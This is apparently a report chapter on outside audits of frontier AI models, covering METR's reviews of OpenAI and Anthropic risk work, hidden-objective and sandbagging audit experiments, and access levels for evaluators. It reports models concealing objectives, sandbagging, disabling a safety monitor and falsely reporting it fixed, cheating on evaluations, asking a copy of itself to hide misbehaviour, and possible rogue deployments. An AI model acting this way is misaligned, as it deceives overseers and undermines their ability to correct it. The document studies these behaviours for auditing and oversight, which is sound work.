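Before the release, OpenAI did allow some outside scrutiny of its methods on a different question, which was how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss-120b. A company can't recall weights once people have downloaded them, and an attacker can train them further. To test this risk, OpenAI's staff first trained the model to comply with harmful requests, then gave it extra training in biology or hacking, using the company's own reinforcement learning software.

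OpenAI concluded that even these versions stayed below the "High" capability threshold in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. It asked three outside reviewers to comment on the method: METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models; SecureBio, which works on biosecurity; and the researcher Daniel Kang.

METR calls the scope of its review "intentionally narrow". OpenAI accepted recommendations only if they concerned additional tests or better ways to draw out dangerous capabilities, were relevant to catastrophic risk, and could be carried out within 14 business days. METR did not assess the model's capabilities as a whole or judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI also did not ask it to consider attackers with more resources than the test assumed, such as a biology start-up that does major retraining and publishes the result for others to build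 on.

OpenAI gave METR an early draft of its research paper, a detailed description of the data and tasks used for the fine-tuning, and transcripts of tests on o4-mini, another OpenAI model fine-tuned in a similar way. The reviewers could then question the researchers in a session that OpenAI says lasted one hour. METR's list of what it received includes neither source code nor access to gpt-oss. SecureBio separately tested a maliciously fine-tuned version of gpt-oss.

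METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as high-urgency. Its own count of what OpenAI did with them is as follows:

| Type of recommendation | Made | Implemented |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out capabilities | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 |

METR also says OpenAI reported adopting nine of the 17. The difference could be a high-urgency recommendation that METR counts as only partly addressed. According to OpenAI's model card, the company acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations from all three reviewers, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked urgent.

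The recommendation that METR considers only partly addressed was to give clear criteria for classifying a model as High. In the model card, OpenAI lists this among the recommendations it implemented and says it "clarified the preparedness criteria". OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not reveal them or explain the reasoning behind them. Readers therefore know that OpenAI judged the model to be below High, but can't check whether it applied a fixed rule.

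### What the review changed

The review clearly affected the biology tests. OpenAI's o3 had already beaten the human experts' scores on three of the company's four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, in which a model must find mistakes in laboratory procedures, so this test could strongly influence whether a model counted as High.

METR asked for extra checks on ProtocolQA. An earlier version had overestimated the models' performance, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version. It also added practice on faulty laboratory procedures to the malicious fine-tuning, which made the attack more realistic. A new test used 52 procedures not available online, so the models could not have memorised the answers. OpenAI also reported how often models failed because they refused to answer rather than lacked the ability.

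These improvements strengthened the evidence, but nothing published shows that they changed OpenAI's conclusion or its decision to release the weights. The preliminary results METR saw were for o4-mini, so there is no earlier gpt-oss result to compare with the final one.

The nondisclosure agreement makes the review's effect even harder to judge. It required METR to get OpenAI's approval before publishing its post, as some other confidential reviews do. METR says this did not alter its conclusions, but OpenAI asked it to remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper. The reference was in METR's discussion of the criteria for High, the point on which METR was still dissatisfied. METR deserves credit for disclosing the removal, but comparing the two versions would have provided some of the best evidence of what the review achieved.

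### Why developers keep the rest private

OpenAI does not explain in its launch post or model card why it withheld the training code and data, but the commercial reason is fairly obvious. OpenAI says it trained gpt-oss with its most advanced techniques, so publishing the code would help rivals copy the models it sells. Fortune notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had admitted that the company was "on the wrong side of history" about opening up its models, but OpenAI still kept the training code closed.

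Eric Xing, the founder of IFM, told Reuters that openness and competitive performance are "not mutually exclusive". K2 Horizon and Olmo are evidence that an organisation can build capable models openly. However, Ai2 is a non-profit, and IFM's release is part of the United Arab Emirates' effort to become a centre for AI, so neither case shows that a company that depends on income from its models could publish its methods without losing customers.

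Developers also face legal risks over their data. Wan and colleagues point to continuing copyright lawsuits, including one that Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. A published list of sources could help authors and publishers bring a claim, so companies have good reason to want secrecy. But some of those claims may be justified, which makes the legal risk a poor reason for the public to accept that secrecy. The risk is also much less relevant to training code.

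The risk of misuse is a stronger reason to withhold some artefacts than others. The software and biology data that OpenAI used to imitate an attacker would be useful to a real one. Code for training a model from scratch would be much less useful, because few attackers can afford millions of hours of processor time. An early checkpoint might lack the finished model's safety training, but OpenAI found that further training can be highly effective at making a model comply with unsafe requests. Attackers can already try this with the released gpt-oss weights.

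All three reasons are weaker when the code and data go to an auditor in confidence instead of to the public. OpenAI has already done this on a small scale by showing METR unpublished details of the fine-tuning data. Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the topics they scored, and suggest that governments consider whether to intervene.

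## An experiment on how much access an auditor needs

OpenAI showed METR details of gpt-oss that it kept from the public, but a developer could show an auditor far more. Experiments can partly answer how much this would help the auditor. In March 2025, Samuel Marks of Anthropic and his co-authors published one of the first direct tests, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a model to pursue a secret objective, then asked four teams with different access to work out what it was.

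### A model with a secret

Developers often train language models using a reward model, a second model that scores answers roughly as human raters would. Reward models make mistakes. For example, one might give a higher score to any answer that recommends bottled water, whether or not the user needs any. A language model trained on those scores could learn to recommend bottled water for the higher score instead of helping the user.

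Marks and his co-authors deliberately built such a model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that they trained it to exploit known biases in reward models, a tendency they call "reward model sycophancy", and not to reveal this objective. The teams therefore couldn't simply ask the model what its objective was. Spotting one of its odd habits would not have been enough either, because the objective was what the habits had in common.

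The teams did not know the objective in advance. Their methods included behavioural tests, analysis of the training data, and interpretability tools, which examine the calculations inside a model. Three of the four teams found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*). Those three had the model's weights and training data. The fourth team could only query the model through an API (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*). *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* adds that success relied heavily on samples of the training data.

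### What four teams can show

The three successes prove that auditors can sometimes discover an objective that a developer has trained a model to conceal. The one failure is much weaker evidence about black-box testing. If access had made no difference and one team was going to fail anyway, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team without the weights and data. Researchers usually want that chance to be below one in 20 before they rule out luck.

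The unsuccessful team lacked both the weights and the training data, so the comparison can't show which it needed more. The model the teams examined had a hidden objective, so the experiment could not measure how often auditors report one in a model that has none.

More teams would help, but Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, explains why they are hard to get. Auditors vary in skill, there are too few experts for a statistically meaningful sample, and nobody can repeat the exercise after learning the answer. Anthropic had AI agents do the audit instead, since they can start fresh each time. An agent with chat, interpretability and data-search tools found the objective in 13% of attempts. In one successful run, it used an interpretability tool to guess that the model recommended bottled water too often, then questioned the model to confirm this.

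The agents tended to fixate on their early ideas. When Anthropic ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools and searches of the training data were both key to the agents' success. This is stronger evidence that each kind of access matters than the human teams could provide. But Anthropic developed and tested the agent on the same exercise, so the success rates may be inflated. Anthropic has since released an open-source replication of the model that other groups can audit.

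### The arithmetic of black-box testing

Queries alone are a poor way to find rare faults. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in 100,000, and a tester picks prompts at random from the kind that users send. Call the probability of a fault on any one prompt p. The chance that a prompt causes no fault is 1 − p, and if the prompts are independent, the chance that n of them in a row cause no fault is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one fault is therefore:

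1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, (1 − p)ⁿ has to equal 0.05. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the number of prompts:

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) = −2.9957 ÷ −0.00001000005 ≈ 299,572

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so a tester can use the shortcut n ≈ 3 ÷ p. Smaller tests are likely to miss the fault:

| Prompts tested | Chance of seeing the fault at least once |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% |
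| 10,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 95% |

A program can easily send 300,000 prompts, but something also has to judge the answers. If an automated judge wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000, the tester will get about 300 false alarms and roughly three real faults. If the test finds no faults, the fault rate is probably below one in 100,000, but a service that handles ten million requests a day could still produce almost 100 dangerous answers daily.

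The calculation also assumes that the test prompts resemble the ones that cause the fault. For the secret refund phrase in the customer-service example, p would be close to zero. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* notes more generally that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black-box system without additional assumptions.

### How training data shortens the search

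An auditor with the training data can look for the cause of a fault and then test for it directly. For the refund model, the auditor could search the transcripts for customers who got a refund without a receipt, which the company's agents were supposed to refuse. The search would turn up a few hundred cases, all containing the same odd phrase. If the phrase works nine times out of ten, the auditor needs only two prompts for a 99% chance of seeing it work:

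1 − (1 − 0.9)² = 0.99

A less precise clue is still useful. If the data narrows the search to a topic on which the fault occurs one time in ten, the auditor needs 29 prompts on that topic for a 95% chance of seeing the fault, compared with 300,000 random prompts.

The auditor still needs some idea of what to search for, and the search won't find faults that come from somewhere else, such as a mistake in the code that calculates rewards.

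Auditors can sometimes get clues about the training data from the model itself. One of the models in AuditBench gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. An AI agent that could only chat with the model rarely noticed this. The researchers gave the agent a tool that makes a model write the user's side of a conversation, based on a technique from the hidden-objective experiment. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, much like those in its training examples. That prompted the agent to compare how the model treated staff of different AI companies. It identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

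### Later blind audits

Other researchers have since run similar tests. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues asked a team to pick out models that deliberately underperformed in evaluations. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested whether Anthropic's own checks would catch a model that sabotaged the company's work. Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, a set of 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests.

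| What the auditor had to find | Auditor and access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate underperformance | One team with queries and the models' internal values, 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
| The same | The same team, now also able to train the models, 80 more person-hours | 2 of 5 |
| Open sabotage | One researcher with transcripts from an automated tester, two hours | 5 of 5 |
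| One of 14 behaviours | AI agent with ordinary chat | Correct in 35.5% of attempts |
| The same | AI agent with the best black-box tool | 58.0% |

Even with access to the models' internals, the team looking for sandbagging did worse than random guessing would have done on average. It missed a sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three models that weren't sandbagging. Once the team could train the models, it caught the one it had missed, because a single correct example was enough to restore the hidden ability. But training sometimes improved the models that weren't sandbagging too. Taylor and colleagues caution that they can't estimate detection rates from one team and so few models.

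The sabotage audit had a much easier target, since nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one saboteur disabled the monitor's checks and reported that the problem was fixed. Even so, the automated tester's summary flagged only one of the three saboteurs. The tester had produced about 2,100 transcripts, and the averages obscured the clear cases of sabotage. The researcher, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, found those cases by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

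In AuditBench, the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and an attempt counted as correct if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right. The most successful tools were black-box ones in which a second model wrote many varied prompts. White-box tools did less well, and one meant to make the audited model more honest reduced the agent's success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%. Models altered this way often falsely confessed to misbehaviour, which misled the agent.

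AuditBench did not let its agents search the training data, which was very important in the hidden-objective experiment. This may explain why the two experiments' results seem to conflict. AuditBench's best tool also needs more access than a normal customer has, because it sends the model raw text without the chat formatting that OpenAI, for example, adds on its own server.

The agents' success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. The agents succeeded in 51% of attempts on the easiest group of models and 22% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool raised the success rate more than about two percentage points above that of ordinary chat. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which group future frontier models would resemble.

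### Trading access for data and computing power

Companies resist giving access, so it would be useful to know whether an auditor could make up for the lack of it with more queries or more computing power. Goyal and colleagues turn this into a measurable question. For each combination of resources, they look for the best score an auditor can achieve:

P(access, data, compute) = best audit score with those resources

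If two combinations give the same score, an auditor could accept either. On a graph, a "level curve" joins all the combinations with the same score, like a contour line on a map. Its slope shows how much of one resource the auditor would need to replace a small amount of another.

To measure the scores, the researchers use a small neural network, called a probe, as the auditor. They first give it only the model's final output, then add the probabilities or raw score behind that output, and then the internal values of more and more layers. They measure data by the number of queries and compute by the size of the probe. The method works only if the researchers already know the right answers, because the probe learns from labelled examples. It also gives only a lower bound, since a cleverer auditor might do better with the same resources. The access scale does not include training data or source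 code, so the study can't show what the unsuccessful team in 2025 was missing.

| Audit task | Models | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating the gap between two groups' average predictions | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and a larger probe helped most; access rarely made much difference |
| Detecting when a developer passes off the answer to a different input as the real one | 1,500 small classifiers | Access mattered most; with only the final prediction, the probe did no better than chance |
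| Detecting lies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | One layer of internal values gave most of the benefit |

The differences make sense. An auditor can measure the gap between two groups from the outputs alone. A dishonest developer can easily substitute one plausible prediction for another, but would find it harder to fake internal values to match.

### A worked case: catching lies

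The lie-detection task used conversations in which a user asks a model whether a statement is true. The model also receives a hidden instruction either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and wrongly answered a question it would otherwise have got right. The probe has access to the question and the reply but not the instruction.

The score is the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average scores were:

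| Access | 100 conversations | 3,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| No internal layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One internal layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

An auditor with one layer and 100 conversations did slightly better than an auditor with no layers and 3,000 conversations. More data helped, but it fully replaced access with only one of the four models, Mistral. Each layer after the first added 0.01 or less on average. For this task, a developer could share one layer and keep the rest private without weakening the audit much.

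The probe was far less reliable on kinds of lie it had not seen before. With the most data and full access, its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one new kind, in which a model changes its answer under pressure, the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. More data often lowered these scores. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie. A real auditor is unlikely to have labelled examples of the lies that matter, so 0.67 is probably more relevant than 0.99. However, a person could catch many of the original lies by looking up the facts, which the probe could not do.

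### When black-box access is enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* reached a firmer conclusion in 2024, when the known outside audits of leading models were mostly black-box. It draws on earlier research instead of a new experiment. It argues, for example, that auditors can find only the problems they think to test for, and that a developer that knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. It also argues that a black-box tester can't separate the model from the filters around it, so a good filter may make a dangerous model look safe.

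With white-box access, auditors can search for bad answers more efficiently and train the model further to see whether it has a dormant harmful ability. Code, documentation and training data help them trace a problem to its source.

Goyal and colleagues' results support this argument for detecting substituted answers but not for measuring a gap between groups. Their lie-detection results partly support it, since a little access gave most of the benefit. In AuditBench, extra access made audits worse when the tools distracted the agents, even though an auditor with the weights can still run every black-box test. Even with the weights, an auditor isn't guaranteed to find every problem, as Goldwasser and colleagues' proofs about undetectable backdoors show.

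*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* is more favourable to black-box testing. It notes that the same tests work whatever is inside the model and that black-box access carries less risk than stronger forms of access. Google went much further in 2021 while lobbying the European Union over its AI Act, claiming that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance, such as testing inputs and outputs, than access to source code.

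Google had a point about performance, because source code doesn't determine how a model behaves. "Always" is too strong, but black-box tests are enough for at least two kinds of claim. One is that a model can do something, such as write working malware, which a single example proves. The other is a claim about averages over a defined set of cases. Suppose a regulator wants to compare a lending model's approval rates for two groups and tests n random applications from each. The margin of error, at 95% confidence, is at most about:

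1.96 × √(0.5 ÷ n)

With 5,000 applications from each group, the margin is two percentage points, however large or complicated the model is. The regulator does need to know that the answers come from the system real applicants use, which it could check by submitting some applications as an ordinary customer or by requiring attestation.

Black-box tests can't establish that a model has no secret trigger, that it isn't hiding an ability, or that the developer trained it as claimed. Readers of an audit therefore need to know exactly what access the auditors had, as the 2024 paper also recommends. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), the auditor received each model's log-odds, a raw score that Goyal and colleagues count as one step of access beyond the final prediction. In Goyal and colleagues' test for substituted answers, that one step was enough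 for the probe to do better than chance.

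## Testing and report reviews under confidentiality agreements

The developer of a commercial model decides how much access each auditor gets, as the researchers do in an experiment. Before the embedded programmes of late 2026, a developer usually gave an outside evaluator short-term access to an unreleased model under contract. The developer chose what else to share and read the evaluator's report before it was published. METR, which reviewed the fine-tuning tests for gpt-oss, has worked under several such agreements and describes their terms in unusual detail.

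### Ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5

Under an unpaid agreement, METR (2026) had API access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days before Anthropic released the model on 22 September 2026. METR wanted to know whether using Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development.

METR tested the model on five tasks. One was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. Such tests help answer the question about future research, but they help much less with the question about the past, because querying a company's model doesn't reveal how fast the company has been working.

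METR drafted a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. Anthropic published the summary in the model's system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model's abilities and risks. METR said it had not tried to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies or to assess whether the model had particular alignment properties.

Anthropic said in the executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) that its own measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. It added that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". That may well be accurate, but METR had not set out to check the determination, and readers could easily assume that an outsider had done so.

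### GPT-5.6 Sol and a measurement that failed

METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI provided the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably with safety restrictions removed. It also supplied the model's raw chain of thought, a guide to running it with OpenAI's Codex software, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk.

METR tried to measure the model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

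| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tests |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of METR's longest and most informative tasks, and METR considered none of the three estimates robust.

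METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, the company under evaluation.

OpenAI also told METR about incidents during its internal use of the model. In some, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had detected and shared these incidents, since its monitoring would then probably catch more serious problems too. But METR warned that it might become more worried if a future model seemed to behave much better. The number of incidents a company finds depends on two things:

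incidents found = incidents that happen × share that monitoring catches

If a hypothetical model misbehaves 200 times and monitoring catches half, the company finds 100 cases. If the company finds only 10 cases with the next model, that model may have misbehaved 20 times with monitoring still catching half, or it may have misbehaved 200 times and learned to hide all but 5% of the cases. METR says a traditional pre-release evaluation can't show whether models are just getting better at evading the monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

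Under the nondisclosure agreement, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. METR had an informal understanding that the teams would check only for confidential information, and says it changed no conclusions because of their review. However, it acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

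### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues treat access to the model, information about it and time as separate, and propose three levels that combine them. Each level includes everything in the one before it. They base the levels partly on the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining the term.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
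|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release; checkpoints; a version that does not refuse; raw chain of thought; the option to turn off safety filters | Topics in the training data; system prompt; the developer's statements about its own tests; details of the safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data; control over how the model picks words; probabilities of possible next words; the filters' responses | Settings for tools and for running the model; detailed methods of the developer's tests | At least 20 business days |
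| AL3 | All internal values and gradients; fine-tuning towards any goal the evaluator defines; direct access to the filters | Detailed contents of the datasets; full internal test reports and transcripts; filter thresholds; rules for employees' access | More than 20 business days |

At AL1, an evaluator can compare the normal model with a version that does not refuse. If the normal model won't give instructions for a cyberattack but the other version gives good ones, the normal model has the ability but refuses to use it. Charnock and colleagues expect evaluators at this level to find mostly obvious problems.

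At AL2, evaluators can see probabilities that they would otherwise have to estimate from thousands of samples. The chance of a particular answer is the product of the chances of its tokens. If a dangerous answer has five tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.1, given the tokens before it, then:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001

A tester who could only sample answers would need about 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing this answer. With access to the model's probabilities, the tester can calculate the answer's frequency from a single pass through the model. But the calculation covers only that exact wording, and the model might give the same dangerous advice in many other ways.

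AL3 lets evaluators examine the model's internal calculations and attack its filters directly. Charnock and colleagues say that this kind of access has been the most useful for finding harmful behaviour in open models, but that no outside evaluator had yet tried it on a closed model. Even AL3 does not include the source code used for training.

The Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had one week, and METR had half the suggested time with Opus 5.5. Short tests also make other kinds of access less valuable, because evaluators with a week can run ready-made tests but can rarely design new ones, repeat those that failed or read hundreds of pages of documents. Developers reply that long tests can delay a release, and that the model may change so much during testing that evaluators test something different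 from what customers get.

Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier developers. They point out that companies had already given some outsiders fine-tuning, word probabilities or details of safety filters. This is good evidence that each part is feasible, but it doesn't show that any company had offered all of them together. They also acknowledge relying on public information, so some evaluators may have had more access than the researchers knew about.

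### A review of Anthropic's argument

An outside evaluator can also check the reasoning in a developer's own risk report. Anthropic tried this in 2025 as practice for possible future obligations under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a very low but not fully negligible risk that the company's models would take harmful actions on their own that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published it alongside an internal review and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

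The report covered nine ways Claude Opus 4 might cause such harm, including inserting backdoors into code, poisoning the training data of later models and copying itself out of Anthropic's control. The company argued that the model was unreliable at long and complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning on them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

A small METR team received the unredacted draft on 20 August 2025 and discussed it with Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. Anthropic also provided its internal review, sample data from its alignment tests and the evidence it had used to conclude that Opus 4 had not crossed an autonomy threshold. Anthropic answered METR's further questions in writing or on calls.

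METR then asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist" of assumptions behind the argument. For example, Anthropic had to say whether it had:

- trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce an ability relevant to its safety thresholds
- penalised the model for revealing bad intentions in its chain of thought
- seen it deliberately do badly in tests, even in earlier checkpoints
- withheld tools or settings that would improve its performance

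METR can't publish Anthropic's answers, but it has described one exchange in which its questions exposed a mistake. Anthropic first indicated that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its thinking. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR found the mistake without reading any training code, but it depended on Anthropic to investigate and to report the result honestly.

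METR also tried to verify the checklist independently by interviewing employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers on Slack and allowed METR to contact them and other staff privately. By the time of the review, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account contained no substantial inconsistencies. The method is sensible, but one interview is very little evidence. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the effective computing power used to train different models.

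### What METR made of the report

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 and the similar Opus 4.1 was very low. An earlier draft of its review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the final version listed nine minor and three significant ones. Some of these were new, so Anthropic had dealt with more than 11 of the original 23.

METR questioned the claim that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning, because a model might never need to write down a simple bad intention, especially if training had discouraged it from doing so. METR was also concerned that Opus 4 might recognise when it was being tested without saying so in its chain of thought, which would make Anthropic's alignment tests less reliable. It also asked how Anthropic had judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data, since either might be easy if the company took few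 precautions.

METR also questioned Anthropic's evidence from the hidden-objective experiment, in which human and AI auditors had found the model's secret. METR thought their success was weak evidence that auditors could find rarer or subtler problems, because the model's habits were common and easy to trigger, and the successful auditors could search its training data.

### Redactions in the 2025 report

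Anthropic showed METR both the full report and the version it planned to publish, and asked METR to comment publicly on the differences. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were good, whether it had balanced its interests fairly against the public's, and whether any of the missing information affected METR's disagreements with the report.

The redactions were fairly small and covered how Anthropic filtered data, trained its models and changed them between generations, and the status of some internal research. METR agreed that such details could help competitors, but asked Anthropic to summarise the information used to rule out a dramatic jump in ability between an older model and Opus 4. Anthropic added a description of what it had shared, but not the estimates themselves.

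Readers still can't check the missing passages, but an outsider who has read them can confirm that the public version marks every cut. METR also submitted its review to Anthropic for approval under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic made no changes.

METR reviewed another sabotage report in March 2026, on Claude Opus 4.6, and again saw an unredacted copy. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) praised the evidence as generally clear but said more analysis would help in places. METR (2026) published two versions of the review, one covering the report dated 11 February and one covering a revision it received on 3 March, and explained in an appendix how the two versions differed. METR agreed with Anthropic, with reservations, that the risk was very low but not negligible.

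### The May 2026 review

METR was much more critical in its 8 May 2026 review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR did not think the section adequately supported this conclusion.

The main problem was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer choices too coarse and the questions poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

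A made-up survey shows how little a small sample can establish. If ten randomly chosen employees all say that a model could not replace a junior researcher, the share of all staff who disagree could still be large. The highest share p that fits the result at 95% confidence satisfies:

(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 26%

Up to a quarter of the staff might therefore think that the model could do the job, and they might be the people who use it most. If one of the ten had left the question blank, only nine answers would remain and the upper limit would rise to 28%. Anthropic made this kind of mistake in its summary, counting one missing response as a "no". The error was probably too small to decide the matter by itself, but a single answer can shift the result of a survey this small.

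METR also objected to the structure of Anthropic's argument, which concentrated on whether a model could fully automate research. AI might accelerate research substantially while people still did part of the work, and faster progress could contribute to the same danger. Evidence that full automation was far off would therefore not rule out that danger.

METR recommended larger surveys with different framing and more detailed answer choices. It also asked Anthropic to report other evidence that might give earlier warning of faster progress.

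METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after Opus 4.6 was released. METR's own evaluations indicated that the model could not carry out research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated such a field. The evaluations are the better evidence, since outsiders would not necessarily hear about automation inside a company. But the model was publicly available, so somebody would probably have noticed if it could take over a whole field.

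Anthropic responded by planning changes to the public report, and METR wrote an updated review to cover them. In this version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. METR (2026) advised readers to use the original review, which covered the report as Anthropic had first supplied it.

The episode is good evidence that an evaluator can publicly criticise a developer even when it has seen confidential material and hopes to work with the company again. It also shows why reviewers should judge a developer's argument separately from its conclusion. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but reporting only that would have hidden the weakness of Anthropic's case.

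### Four developers in one assessment

A review of a single model can miss risks from other systems that the company uses internally. In late 2025, METR (2025) set out a plan to assess whole companies periodically and combine the results into reports on the industry. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the first report, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which METR published in May.

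Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how quickly the technology was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved what non-public information it could disclose, METR wrote the public report.

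METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It looked at what the agents could do, whether they might try to start one, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It concluded that agents plausibly could have started small rogue deployments in February and March 2026, but could not have made them very hard to find or shut down. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

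The companies could not veto the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments. This arrangement gave METR more editorial independence than its agreement with OpenAI over GPT-5.6 Sol did, but the companies still had considerable influence.

Any participant could have left without public notice before it approved the use of its information, so a company could easily have withdrawn to hide an embarrassing result. All four companies that METR names stayed to the end, but readers can't know whether others joined and left.

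The companies could also remove or anonymise their own information. METR disclosed these changes only when it thought the missing details were highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It also says it needed to maintain good relationships with the companies, so it had "a relatively high bar" for challenging redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it avoided obvious comparisons between companies. These choices may have been necessary to get four competitors to take part, but they make the report much less useful to readers who want to know which company has the weakest safeguards.

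### Eleven weeks at Anthropic, with most of the evidence removed

Anthropic published another risk report in August 2026. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing it, was authorised to request an external review but had not. METR reviewed parts of the report at Anthropic's invitation. In October it published a review of the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings, according to METR's *Updates*, and on 5 November it published one on automated research.

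The November review involved far more access than a normal pre-release test. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR spent 11 weeks examining internal test scores and data on how Anthropic trains its models, and interviewing the people who build them. METR also saw scores for three internal models that were better than any the public had used.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

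These findings bear directly on a threshold in Anthropic's policy, which Rodriguez describes as AI speeding up research enough to make two years of progress in one. On a simple reading of METR's central estimates, progress was 2 times as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase:

1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8

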